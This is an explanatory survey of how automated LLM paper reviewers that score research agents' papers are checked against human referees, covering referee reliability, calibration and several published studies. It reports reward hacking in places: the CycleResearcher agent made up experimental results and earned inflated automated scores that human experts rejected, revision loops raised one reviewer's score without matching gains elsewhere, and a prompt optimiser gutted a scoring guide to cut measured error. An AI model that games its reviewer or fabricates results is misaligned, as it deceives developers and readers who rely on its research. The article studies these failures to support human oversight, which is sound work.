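# Anchoring automated paper reviews to human judgment: calibration sets, random audits and escalation

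## How research agents come to be scored by automated reviewers

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research and writes it up as a paper with little human help. An automated reviewer is a language model, or a panel of them, that reads a paper and returns a score and usually a written review. Developers now often have an automated reviewer grade an agent's papers, and use the grades to decide which papers to keep and how to change the agent. The grades stand in for the opinions of referees, the human experts who review papers for journals and conferences. Anchoring means comparing the grades with referees' opinions often enough to notice when they differ.

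The basic measurement is the gap, defined as the automated reviewer's score minus the mean referee score for the same paper, on the same scale. If the automated reviewer gives a paper 7 out of 10 and three referees give it 4, 5 and 6, the gap is +2. A gap that is the same for every paper does little harm, because anyone can subtract it. Drift, a change in the average gap over time, is more harmful because a rising automated score then no longer means that referees would rate the papers higher.

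Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, particularly from ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Its referees score papers from 1 to 10, and acceptance begins at roughly 6.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer, writes the paper and passes it to an Automated Reviewer, which generates five reviews and then a verdict. On papers from after the model's training data ends, the verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) of 66 percent, the same as human reviewers in a 2021 consistency experiment at another conference. They then used the automated scores to compare versions of their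 system, and concluded that newer models and more computing power produce better papers. Outside referees reviewed three of the papers for a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. One paper's scores averaged 6.33, and the organisers would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated reviewers into models fine-tuned on human reviews, groups of models that split the reviewing job between them, and models trained by reinforcement learning. All of them produce a score, and this section is about how developers use it.

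### Three kinds of pressure on the score

A developer who only looks at the score puts no pressure on it. The pressure comes from choosing, revising or training by it.

When a developer uses an automated reviewer to choose among drafts, the agent writes many and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, and the error in the winning draft's score probably raised it. In the simplest model, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, error's share of the winner's expected gain over the average draft equals its share of the variance in scores. So if error accounts for half of that variance, half of the expected gain comes from error and not from better quality.

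Revising means feeding the review back to the agent and repeating until the score is high enough. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, built at Google, that stops when the score reaches 8 or the budget of rounds runs out. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and the agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism. Across 49 research problems, ScholarPeer's average score was 5.2 for first drafts, 6.9 after one round and 7.6 after two. Nam and colleagues also scored the drafts with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the loop. Its average scores were 5.6, 5.8 and 5.7, and the share of papers it would accept rose from 49 to 73.5 percent in the first round, then slipped to 69.4 percent in the second. The Stanford reviewer's results therefore improved after the first round but not after the second, even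 though ScholarPeer's average rose by another 0.7 points.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *AppliedScientist*, after five rounds of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which had been rejected. The average score from the reviewer guiding the revisions rose by 1.16 points, and the average from the Stanford reviewer rose by 0.65. Both figures use each paper's best-scoring revision, so they partly reflect selection. Vats and colleagues interpret the increases as a real gain in quality. There is some support for this, since the agent resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing baselines, and adding a missing baseline improves a paper. However, it resolved only 2 of 18 complaints about the idea itself. *HLER* (2026) reports the same pattern over 12 runs of an agent for empirical economics. The overall score went from 4.8 to 5.9 to 6.3, with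 clarity up by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3.

But a second automated reviewer can have the same biases as the first, since both are language models, and no human referee scored the revised papers in any of these three studies.

Using the automated reviewer's score in training affects the agent most, because the score becomes the reward that shapes its weights. Whatever the reviewer overrates will then turn up in every later paper, including papers that nobody selected or revised. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, adds that the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the agent, which makes the reviewer easier for the agent to game.

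This can happen even if the agent isn't deceitful. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that we should expect any automated signal that steers attention between papers to become an optimisation target, and that it is hopeless to look for a reviewer that can't be gamed. On that view, developers have to assume this pressure exists and measure its effect.

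### CycleResearcher

CycleResearcher dates from 2024 and is long out of date as a research agent. It is still a useful example, because its developers both trained on the score and chose by it, and then asked human experts to read the results. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 with over 16,000 reviewer comments, and trained a language model on most of them. This automated reviewer, CycleReviewer, writes several simulated reviews of a paper, from the harshest to the kindest, and averages their scores.
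2. They trained a second model, the agent, on 12,696 published machine learning papers, so that it could write a full paper from a list of references.
3. They gave the agent reference lists from recent papers, and it wrote three papers for each list. CycleReviewer scored all three. The best-scored and worst-scored papers became a training pair.
4. They trained the agent on these pairs, had the updated agent write new papers, and repeated the process.

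The training step uses a method called SimPO. For a reference list $x$, a best-scored paper $y_w$ and a worst-scored paper $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the agent assigns to a text, $|y|$ is the text's length, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. In words: make the winner more probable per word than the loser, by a margin. Weng and colleagues added a second term that keeps the winner's own probability high, without which the agent began to repeat itself. Referees appear nowhere in the formula. Their only influence is through the reviews that CycleReviewer learned from in step 1, all of which concern papers by people.

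CycleReviewer did well on such papers. Its scores differed from the mean of a paper's other human reviewers by 0.92 points on average, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. The agent's papers were different because the agent made up its experimental results to save time. A reviewer that reads only the text can reward an impressive table even if no experiment produced it.

Training on the score modestly raised the average for the smallest version of the agent, from 5.12 to 5.36. The average rose much more, from 5.36 to 7.02, when Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept those with the highest scores. Published conference papers averaged 5.69 from the same reviewer. Taken at face value, these scores mean the selected papers were considerably better than published conference papers.

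The human experts did not agree. Three natural language processing researchers with reviewing experience each read 10 of this agent's papers that the best-of-100 procedure had selected, and gave them an average score of 4.8. Referees at ICLR 2024 gave an average of 5.5 to all submissions and 6.4 to accepted ones.

The data do not quite support a direct comparison between the automated score of 7.02 and the experts' score of 4.8. The papers were selected the same way for both scores, but Weng and colleagues do not state that the experts read the same papers that produced the 7.02, and they do not report automated scores for the papers the experts did read. The human sample is also small, at most 30 papers. A more serious problem is that the three experts scored no human-written papers for comparison, only papers from this agent and from an early version of The AI Scientist (which got 3.6).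 If the experts were strict markers, that would explain part of the 2.2-point difference. They also scored no unselected papers, so it is unclear how much of the difference the selection created.

Even allowing for these objections, the order is reversed. CycleReviewer scored the selected papers more than a point above accepted human work, while the experts scored them more than a point and a half below that work. The three experts would have to be very strict for strictness to explain the reversal. Weng and colleagues list reward hacking, in which the agent exploits flaws in the reviewer without improving the research, among the limitations of their design.

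### What can move the gap

Suppose a developer finds that the average gap has grown since last year. There are three possible causes, and they call for different repairs. Write $a_t(x)$ for the automated score of paper $x$ at time $t$, $h_t(x)$ for the mean score that referees would give it at that time, and $D_t$ for the papers that the agent is then writing. The average gap is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\left[a_t(x) - h_t(x)\right]$$

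and everything with a $t$ on it can change. Between time 0 and time 1 the change splits into three parts:

$$G_1 - G_0 = \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[a_1 - a_0] + \left(\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[a_0 - h_0] - \mathbb{E}_{D_0}[a_0 - h_0]\right) - \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[h_1 - h_0]$$

The first term is reviewer drift, in which the automated reviewer has changed, through a new model version or prompt, and now scores the same papers differently. The term in large brackets is paper drift, in which the reviewer is the same but the agent now writes papers on which the reviewer and the referees disagree more, or less, than before. The last term is a change in the referees' standard.

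In an invented example, the gap between the automated reviewer's scores and the human referees' scores grows from 0.5 to 1.5 points. A new model version scores the same papers 0.4 points higher. The agent's papers have also drifted, so the old reviewer and the old referees would now differ by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, which adds 0.7. Referees have become 0.1 points more generous, which subtracts 0.1. Paper drift is not the same as a change in quality, because the gap stays the same if the papers improve and both scores rise equally.

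Reviewer drift can be large. Nam and colleagues scored six publicly released CycleResearcher papers with two current automated reviewers and got averages of 1.0 and 2.8. CycleReviewer had given the same agent's papers an average above 5. The six papers may not be typical of those behind the older average, but the choice of papers alone is unlikely to explain a difference of several points.

The referees' standard is the easiest of the three to forget, since referees are what everything else gets compared to. One way it could move is that referees have started using language models too. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimate that 27 percent of reviews at the latest ICLR in their data contained substantial machine-written text, nearly double the share a year earlier. When a paper without such text received both kinds of review, the machine-assisted ones scored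 it about 0.24 points higher on average. Put those numbers together and the average referee score goes up by roughly 0.03 points in a year, which is nothing to worry about yet. Tastes can shift for other reasons as well: *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) takes up the question with 124,000 ICLR reviews. (Individual referees also disagree a good deal with one another, which is noise and not drift.)

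### Do language models favour their own kind of writing?

One suspected source of paper drift is self-preference, a model's tendency to give higher scores to text like its own. If automated reviewers have this tendency, a reviewer that agrees with referees on human-written papers will still overrate an agent's papers, and will overrate them more as training pushes the agent towards the style the reviewer scores highly.

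*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written and agent-written papers under automated review. The human-written set was 100 ICLR papers, ten from each of ten topics. A research agent wrote another 100 papers from keywords extracted from the first set, using predicted results in place of real experiments. A review agent built on DeepSeek-R1 put all 200 through a simulated conference with three reviewers, author replies, second opinions and a summary by an area chair. A paper was accepted if its average score was 6 or more.

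The simulated conference accepted 78 percent of the machine-written papers and 49 percent of the human-written ones, although their average scores differed by only about a quarter of a point (6.21 and 5.94). Many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold, so the small difference in scores produced a large difference in acceptance rates.

Li and colleagues tested whether the machine-written papers really were better. They took the 15 pairs with the largest score differences in favour of the machine and asked people to pick the better paper in each pair without knowing who wrote which. Two annotators judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgements and the machine's in 33.3 percent, and the rest were ties.

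That is 17 judgements against 10. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four. Six of the 13 annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three had co-authored the study. The 15 pairs are also the ones where an error by the automated reviewer was most likely to show, so they are weak evidence about the other 85. However, the human papers were at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues had removed their figures and appendices to hide the authorship. The fair reading is that the annotators did not confirm the automated reviewer's preference in the cases where it was strongest, but the test is too small to establish that the human papers were better.

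"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name for this effect. GPT-4o and a Gemini model also scored the DeepSeek-written papers higher on a subset of the topics, so the effect does not depend on a model recognising its own work. Style seems a likelier cause. When Li and colleagues had a language model polish 40 percent of the text of human-written papers while keeping the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the whole difference between the two groups. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested the effect of tone on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, using six language models as reviewers. Confident rewrites almost always scored higher than hesitant ones.

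There is serious evidence from real conferences against the idea that machine-assisted reviews favour machine-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs, and machine-assisted reviews at first seemed to favour machine-assisted papers by an extra 0.38 points. When they compared only reviews of the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.10 (p = 0.058). Their explanation is that machine-assisted reviews are more lenient towards weak papers in general, and machine-assisted papers are more often weak.

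Those reviews were written by people using a language model, but Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself. The gap for these was 1.62 points for human-written ICLR 2025 papers and 2.25 for machine-assisted ones. Among accepted papers, it was about 0.7 for both groups. Almost all of GPT-4o's scores fell between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. The gap is therefore roughly 6.5 minus the referees' score, so weak papers get a large gap even without any favouritism.

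Both effects are probably real. Leniency towards weak papers cannot explain the results of the polishing and tone experiments, which changed the wording but kept the content, and the pattern at real conferences does not necessarily come from a preference for style. The difference matters when a developer tries to correct the automated reviewer. Leniency can be measured on weak papers written by people, and ICLR has thousands of these with referee scores. Detecting a preference for the agent's style requires referees to read the agent's own papers, and that style keeps changing under [the pressure described above](#).

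A calibration set is a collection of papers with known referee scores. It shows how far the automated reviewer's scores differ from the referees' on those papers, and rescoring a frozen copy of the set at intervals shows whether the reviewer has changed. A random audit sends referees new papers chosen by chance, with a known probability, to measure the same difference on the agent's current work. Escalation sends referees the papers on which automated reviewers disagree. This focuses limited referee time on scores that look doubtful, but it misses any paper that all the automated reviewers overrate by a similar amount.

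## How reliable human referees are as a reference

All three checks compare an automated score with referees' opinions of the same paper. But referees often disagree, so a developer needs to know how much of a referee's score depends on the paper rather than on who reviewed it.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS measured how consistent its referees were by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs that year, describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10 percent of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the referees randomly into two groups, and had each group review the chosen papers independently. The committees disagreed about 43 (26 percent) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other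 44, but they both accepted only 22 of the same papers. A different draw of referees would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and researchers often complained that its decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23 percent. If each had accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1 percent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so refereeing removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent, almost the same as in 2014.

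In some ways these figures understate how reliable referees are. The area chairs, who oversee the referees, had marked many decisions as ones that could have gone the other way. If those count as agreement, the disagreement falls to 16 percent. Some authors also replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which would push the two verdicts apart. But 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews were counted as agreement in the 23 percent figure. Without those papers, the disagreement rises to 26.6 percent.

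The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights", and only three were on both lists. This is a problem for a developer who keeps only an agent's best papers, because referees find those hardest to rank.

### Reliability and the ceiling on agreement

A simple model shows what this noise does to a comparison with an automated reviewer. Write referee $j$'s score for paper $i$ as

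$$h_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the average score that an unlimited number of referees would give the paper, and $e_{ij}$ is this referee's personal deviation from it. The correlation between two referees is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from $q$:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Averaging $k$ referees divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. The mean score then has a reliability of

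$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

which is the correlation to expect between the mean scores of two separate panels of $k$ referees. Now imagine a perfect automated reviewer, whose score is exactly $q_i$ for every paper. It still can't predict the personal deviations, so its correlation with a single referee is only $\sqrt{r}$, and its correlation with the mean of $k$ referees is $\sqrt{R_k}$. These are ceilings on the agreement that a developer can hope to see.

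The Stanford Agentic Reviewer reports a correlation of 0.41 between two human referees. At that value, three referees together have a reliability of about 0.68, and the ceiling on correlation with a single referee is about 0.64. The table also gives results for r = 0.30.

| Referees per paper | Reliability, r = 0.41 | Ceiling, r = 0.41 | Reliability, r = 0.30 | Ceiling, r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
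| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Suppose an automated reviewer correlates with a single referee at 0.41, the same as two referees correlate with each other. Its developer can truthfully claim "human-level agreement", but this is a lower bar than it sounds, because the ceiling for that correlation is 0.64. Dividing 0.41 by 0.64 gives the automated reviewer's correlation with $q$, which is also 0.64. The automated reviewer is therefore about as good as one referee drawn at random, and clearly worse than the mean of three referees, which correlates with $q$ at 0.82.

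The formulas assume that referees deviate independently of one another, and the NeurIPS data suggest that referees on the same committee don't. Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 scores into the quality on which referees agree (variance 1.28), each referee's general strictness (0.24) and personal opinion about the particular paper (1.27). With strictness removed, half of the remaining variance is personal opinion, so two referees should correlate at 0.50. By the formula above, the averages of two three-person committees should then correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. (Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 directly with the 0.50 and call the two consistent, but the 0.50 applies to single referees, and averages should agree better than that.)

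In 2021 the correlation between committee averages was 0.58 before the authors replied and 0.59 at the end. Working backwards through the formula from either year's figures, with three referees per committee, gives an $r$ of about 0.3. The figure within committees is probably higher because members discuss the papers and move towards each other's scores. If the referees whose scores gave the 0.41 had also seen each other's reviews, the right-hand columns of the table may be more accurate. It is therefore better to collect referees' scores before they confer.

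The formulas also assume that the referees are interchangeable and the papers are as varied as those used to estimate $r$. An agent's papers may well resemble one another more than conference submissions do. If the variance of $q$ were half as large and referees' deviations stayed the same, an $r$ of 0.41 would fall to 0.26.

Referees can still serve as a reference for the average gap. Independent deviations cancel out over many papers, so they make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. But errors that all referees share are part of $q$, and adding more referees won't remove them. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly and still be wrong because both choose papers by counting references.

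Cortes and Lawrence looked for errors of this kind by checking how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers they could trace, referees' scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that the referees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and any correlation will look weaker among accepted papers because their scores cover a narrower range. Still, this result and the near-total disagreement about spotlights suggest that referee scores are much more informative about weak papers than about strong ones.

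### Referee reports written with language models

The ceiling also holds only if the automated reviewer's errors are unrelated to the referees' personal deviations, which is no longer true when a referee pastes in a review written by a language model.

AI-generated reviews are now common. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, using labels from the commercial detector EditLens. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated. Pangram, the company that makes the detector, found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews. It also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none were classed as fully AI-generated.

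But the 21 percent depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a rival method and compares it with EditLens on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens labelled 24 percent of the reviews as AI-generated and another 32 percent as human reviews refined by a model. Sem-Detect's figures were 5 and 61 percent. Both methods therefore find a model's involvement in most reviews, but they differ on how many reviews a model wrote entirely. That share matters most for anchoring, because a referee who uses a model only to tidy the prose may still choose the score unaided.

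ICLR allows referees to use language models as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Bans don't work very well. ICML, another large machine learning conference, assigned its 2026 referees either to a policy that prohibited language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that in a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted to using one anyway. The organisers had also put hidden watermarks in the papers to catch offenders, but these flagged only about 1 percent of all reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues. The problem extends beyond computer science. Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, cites an analysis in which nearly 40 percent of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* showed some AI-generated text.

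These reviews can hide a gap. Let $c$ be the share of supposed referee reports that a model wrote, and suppose that those reports give the same scores on average as the developer's automated reviewer. The developer will then measure a gap of

$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,G$$

With $c$ at 21 percent, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.58. If $c$ later rises to 40 percent, the measured gap falls to 1.2, and the developer may conclude that the automated reviewer has improved. This is a pessimistic case. Sharma and colleagues found that real machine-assisted reviews give scores only about a quarter of a point higher than other reviews. At ICML, the organisers randomly assigned some of the referees to an AI-use policy, and the policy had almost no effect on scores. That trial offers only limited reassurance, since many referees in the no-AI group used a model anyway and the permissive policy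 didn't allow fully generated reviews.

Contamination probably distorts correlations more than averages. Baumann and colleagues had GPT and Claude models review 60 ICLR papers, and the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. If 21 percent of the "human" reviews in a reference set came from similar models, the expected correlation with a randomly chosen review would rise from 0.15 to roughly 0.22 with no change in the automated reviewer. Referees who use the same model will also agree with each other more often, which raises $r$ and makes the reference look more reliable than it is.

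### The objection that referees are the wrong standard

Because human referees are so noisy, some researchers question whether automated reviewers should be judged against them at all. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the 2025 NeurIPS tutorial *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* that past review scores are subjective and biased, so a model that predicts them well may just have learned the biases. He would rather test automated reviewers on what peer review is for, such as catching errors deliberately planted in a paper.

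A stronger version of the objection is that automated reviewers already outperform referees. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) tested this with reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before journal submission. The sample was 124 drafts and 134 expert reviews, mostly from the social sciences. The reviews were unusually good, and 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

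Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then made blind comparisons between the AI and expert reviews. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30.

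The AI reviews also seem to have been more accurate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, in which 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI reviews' claims (5 percent) found the claim incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 for the experts' (16 percent).

The main criticism concerns the judges. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that AI models tend to make similar judgments, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence. The correlation of 0.49 between automated scores suggests that using models from two companies doesn't fully solve this. The human editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could see whether a review was thorough and clear but couldn't easily tell whether its criticisms were correct. Erz (2026), in *Gary King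 is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further complaints that a language model produced the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields.

People who judge reviews may be swayed by appearance. Shah and colleagues padded real reviews with useless text, such as a second copy of the paper's abstract. Other researchers rated the padded versions higher, at 4.29 on a seven-point scale against 3.73 for the originals.

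King and Worthington anticipated some of this. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length, and when a model rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) adds that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full manuscript. So length and style alone probably don't explain the result. But these checks rely on an AI judge, and the only human judgements are the 30 from the editors.

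*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems because its judges were 45 scientists who worked in the papers' subfields. They spent 469 hours on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, rating 2,960 individual criticisms, some from the journals' own referees and some from three AI models. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

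On a composite of the three criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, and the best-rated referee of each paper scored 48.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically level with the best-rated referee, and all three models beat the worst-rated one on every criterion. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated referee did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. King and Worthington found that their model was more accurate than the experts, possibly because it was newer and they compared it with all the experts instead of the best one for each paper.

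Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the referees averaged almost nine. This helped the models, because a reviewer who lists only the most important points will have a better average than one who also mentions typos. When whole reviews are compared, GPT-5.2 equals or beats the best-rated referee on 48.6 percent of papers, according to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon. That is still impressive, given that the comparison is with the best of up to three referees.

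Evidence from authors is more mixed. In 2026, the AI conference AAAI gave every paper under full review an additional AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the authors and referees, and the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. Li cites a smaller study in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Taken together, the studies make it hard to argue that referees write better reviews than current models, which are at least competitive with good referees.

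### A good review can come with a bad score

These studies don't show that developers can stop checking automated scores against referees. They measured the quality of written reviews, but a research agent is usually optimised for a score. That score is a valid target only if higher-scoring papers are better, and if this stays true after the agent has learned what raises the score.

King and Worthington's data can't settle this, because rapidPeer tells its experts not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. The experts wrote advice for improving a draft and gave no verdict to compare with the model's. Turner also points out that the results don't cover the other job of peer review, helping editors decide what to publish. Kim and colleagues rated criticisms one at a time and argue that matching referees' verdicts is a separate question.

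To turn a list of criticisms into a score, a reviewer has to decide how much each one matters. Current models appear to be bad at this. The AAAI survey found that AI reviews had trouble judging which problems were most significant, and scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained that the models exaggerated minor issues. A model can identify four real flaws in a paper and still give it a 7 when referees would give it a 4.

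Scores at ICLR 2026 show this kind of mismatch. On the 60 papers that Baumann and colleagues tested, the average score was 7.3 from GPT, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from humans. They also looked at 8,015 papers that had received at least one human and one AI-generated review at the real conference. A random accepted paper had a higher average score than a random rejected one 82 percent of the time with human scores and 71 percent of the time with AI scores. Part of that difference probably comes from averaging, since a typical paper in this group would have had two or three human reviews and only one from a model. People also made the final decisions, and they may have paid more attention to human reviewers.

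Neither King and Worthington nor Kim and colleagues tested papers that had been optimised, through training or selection, to score well with the models reviewing them. CycleReviewer and the human experts disagreed sharply about papers optimised in this way.

Baumann and colleagues give the best reason to keep using referees despite their noise. Different referees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a developer averages their scores. Models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, and an agent that learns to exploit one automated reviewer may well be able to exploit the others too. With enough papers, scores from noisy but independent referees can reveal a growing gap between automated scores and human judgment. This only works while the referees stay independent, so those who provide anchoring scores should decide on those scores without consulting a language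 model, even if a model would have helped them write a better review.

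## Calibration sets: fitting automated scores to papers that referees have judged

Conferences have collected referee scores for tens of thousands of papers, and a developer can use them to fit an automated reviewer's scores to referees' scores. This needs no new refereeing, so a calibration set takes the least human effort of the three checks. The drawback is that people wrote almost all of these papers, while the developer wants to score papers written by an agent.

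### The procedure

1. Draw a sample of papers that referees have scored, including rejected ones.
2. Hide the outcome from the automated reviewer. Delete author names, acknowledgements and any header that shows where the paper appeared, and switch off web search.
3. Score every paper with the same model version, prompt and settings that will later score the agent's papers.
4. On one part of the sample, fit a map that turns automated scores into estimates of referees' scores or decisions.
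5. Apply the map, unchanged, to the remaining papers and compare the results with what the referees decided.

An automated reviewer's measured agreement with referees can depend heavily on which papers are sampled. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had a language model compare ICLR 2025 papers in pairs and turned the results into decisions to accept or reject. They measured agreement with referees by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.267 on 232 papers spread evenly across the range of scores, but 0.076 on all 11,513 submissions, because most real submissions are close to the borderline. A calibration set should therefore have roughly the same mix of quality as the papers the automated reviewer will later score.

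Hiding the outcome is also difficult. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that the public file of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, revised after review, while the public file of a rejected paper is the version the referees saw. An automated reviewer may therefore prefer the accepted papers partly because their authors have already improved them. Alharbi recovered only 16 original versions from the Internet Archive. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, avoided the problem by downloading 50 submissions before the revised versions appeared.

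The simplest map is an acceptance threshold, such as "accept anything that scores 7 or more". A linear map shifts and stretches the scores, and a regression can combine several sub-scores into one. A developer can also revise the prompt until the scores match the referees', which changes the reviews as well as the scores.

### What a monotone map can correct

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, use a linear map that gives the automated scores the same mean and spread as the referees' scores:

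$$a'(x) = \alpha\,a(x) + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_a}, \qquad \beta = \mu_h - \alpha\,\mu_a$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the calibration set, with the subscript $a$ for automated scores and $h$ for referees' scores. Because $\alpha$ is positive, the correction keeps the papers in the same order, as does every monotone map (one that always gives a higher output for a higher input). Such a map can bring the average gap on the calibration set to zero, but it can't separate papers with the same score or change the rank correlation, which measures how similarly the reviewer and the referees order the papers.

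Huang and Zhou demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that read only titles and abstracts. When a score of 6 counted as acceptance, it rejected only 0.5 percent of the papers that referees had scored below 6, and kappa was 0.004. Huang and Zhou then raised the threshold until the model rejected 59.5 percent of the papers, the same share as the referees. Kappa rose to 0.112, although the ranking of the papers had not changed. Because the model ranked papers badly, kappa was still far below the 0.341 of a single referee, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often.

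Calibrating scores with a monotone correction does not change how papers rank, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of an agent's drafts will keep the same one. Training on pairs of best-scored and worst-scored papers, as in CycleResearcher, will also use the same pairs. The correction matters when the developer reports the score to other people or compares it with a fixed number, such as the 8 at which ScientistTwo stops revising.

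It also follows that average distance from the referees' scores is a poor test of an automated reviewer. Imagine one that gives every paper the same score, the overall average. In the notation of the previous section, its expected squared distance from the mean of $k$ referees is

$$\operatorname{Var}(q) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{k}$$

while that of one additional referee is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{k}$$

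The constant score, which can be given without reading the paper, is closer to a referee's score than another referee's is whenever $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(e)$. This happens when two referees' scores correlate at less than 0.5, as they usually do.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar failure in a language model that rated software quality from 1 to 5. A second model was rewriting the first model's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human ones, and it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The ratings became unreadable, so the software substituted a 3 for each of them. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection program therefore promoted the broken prompt.

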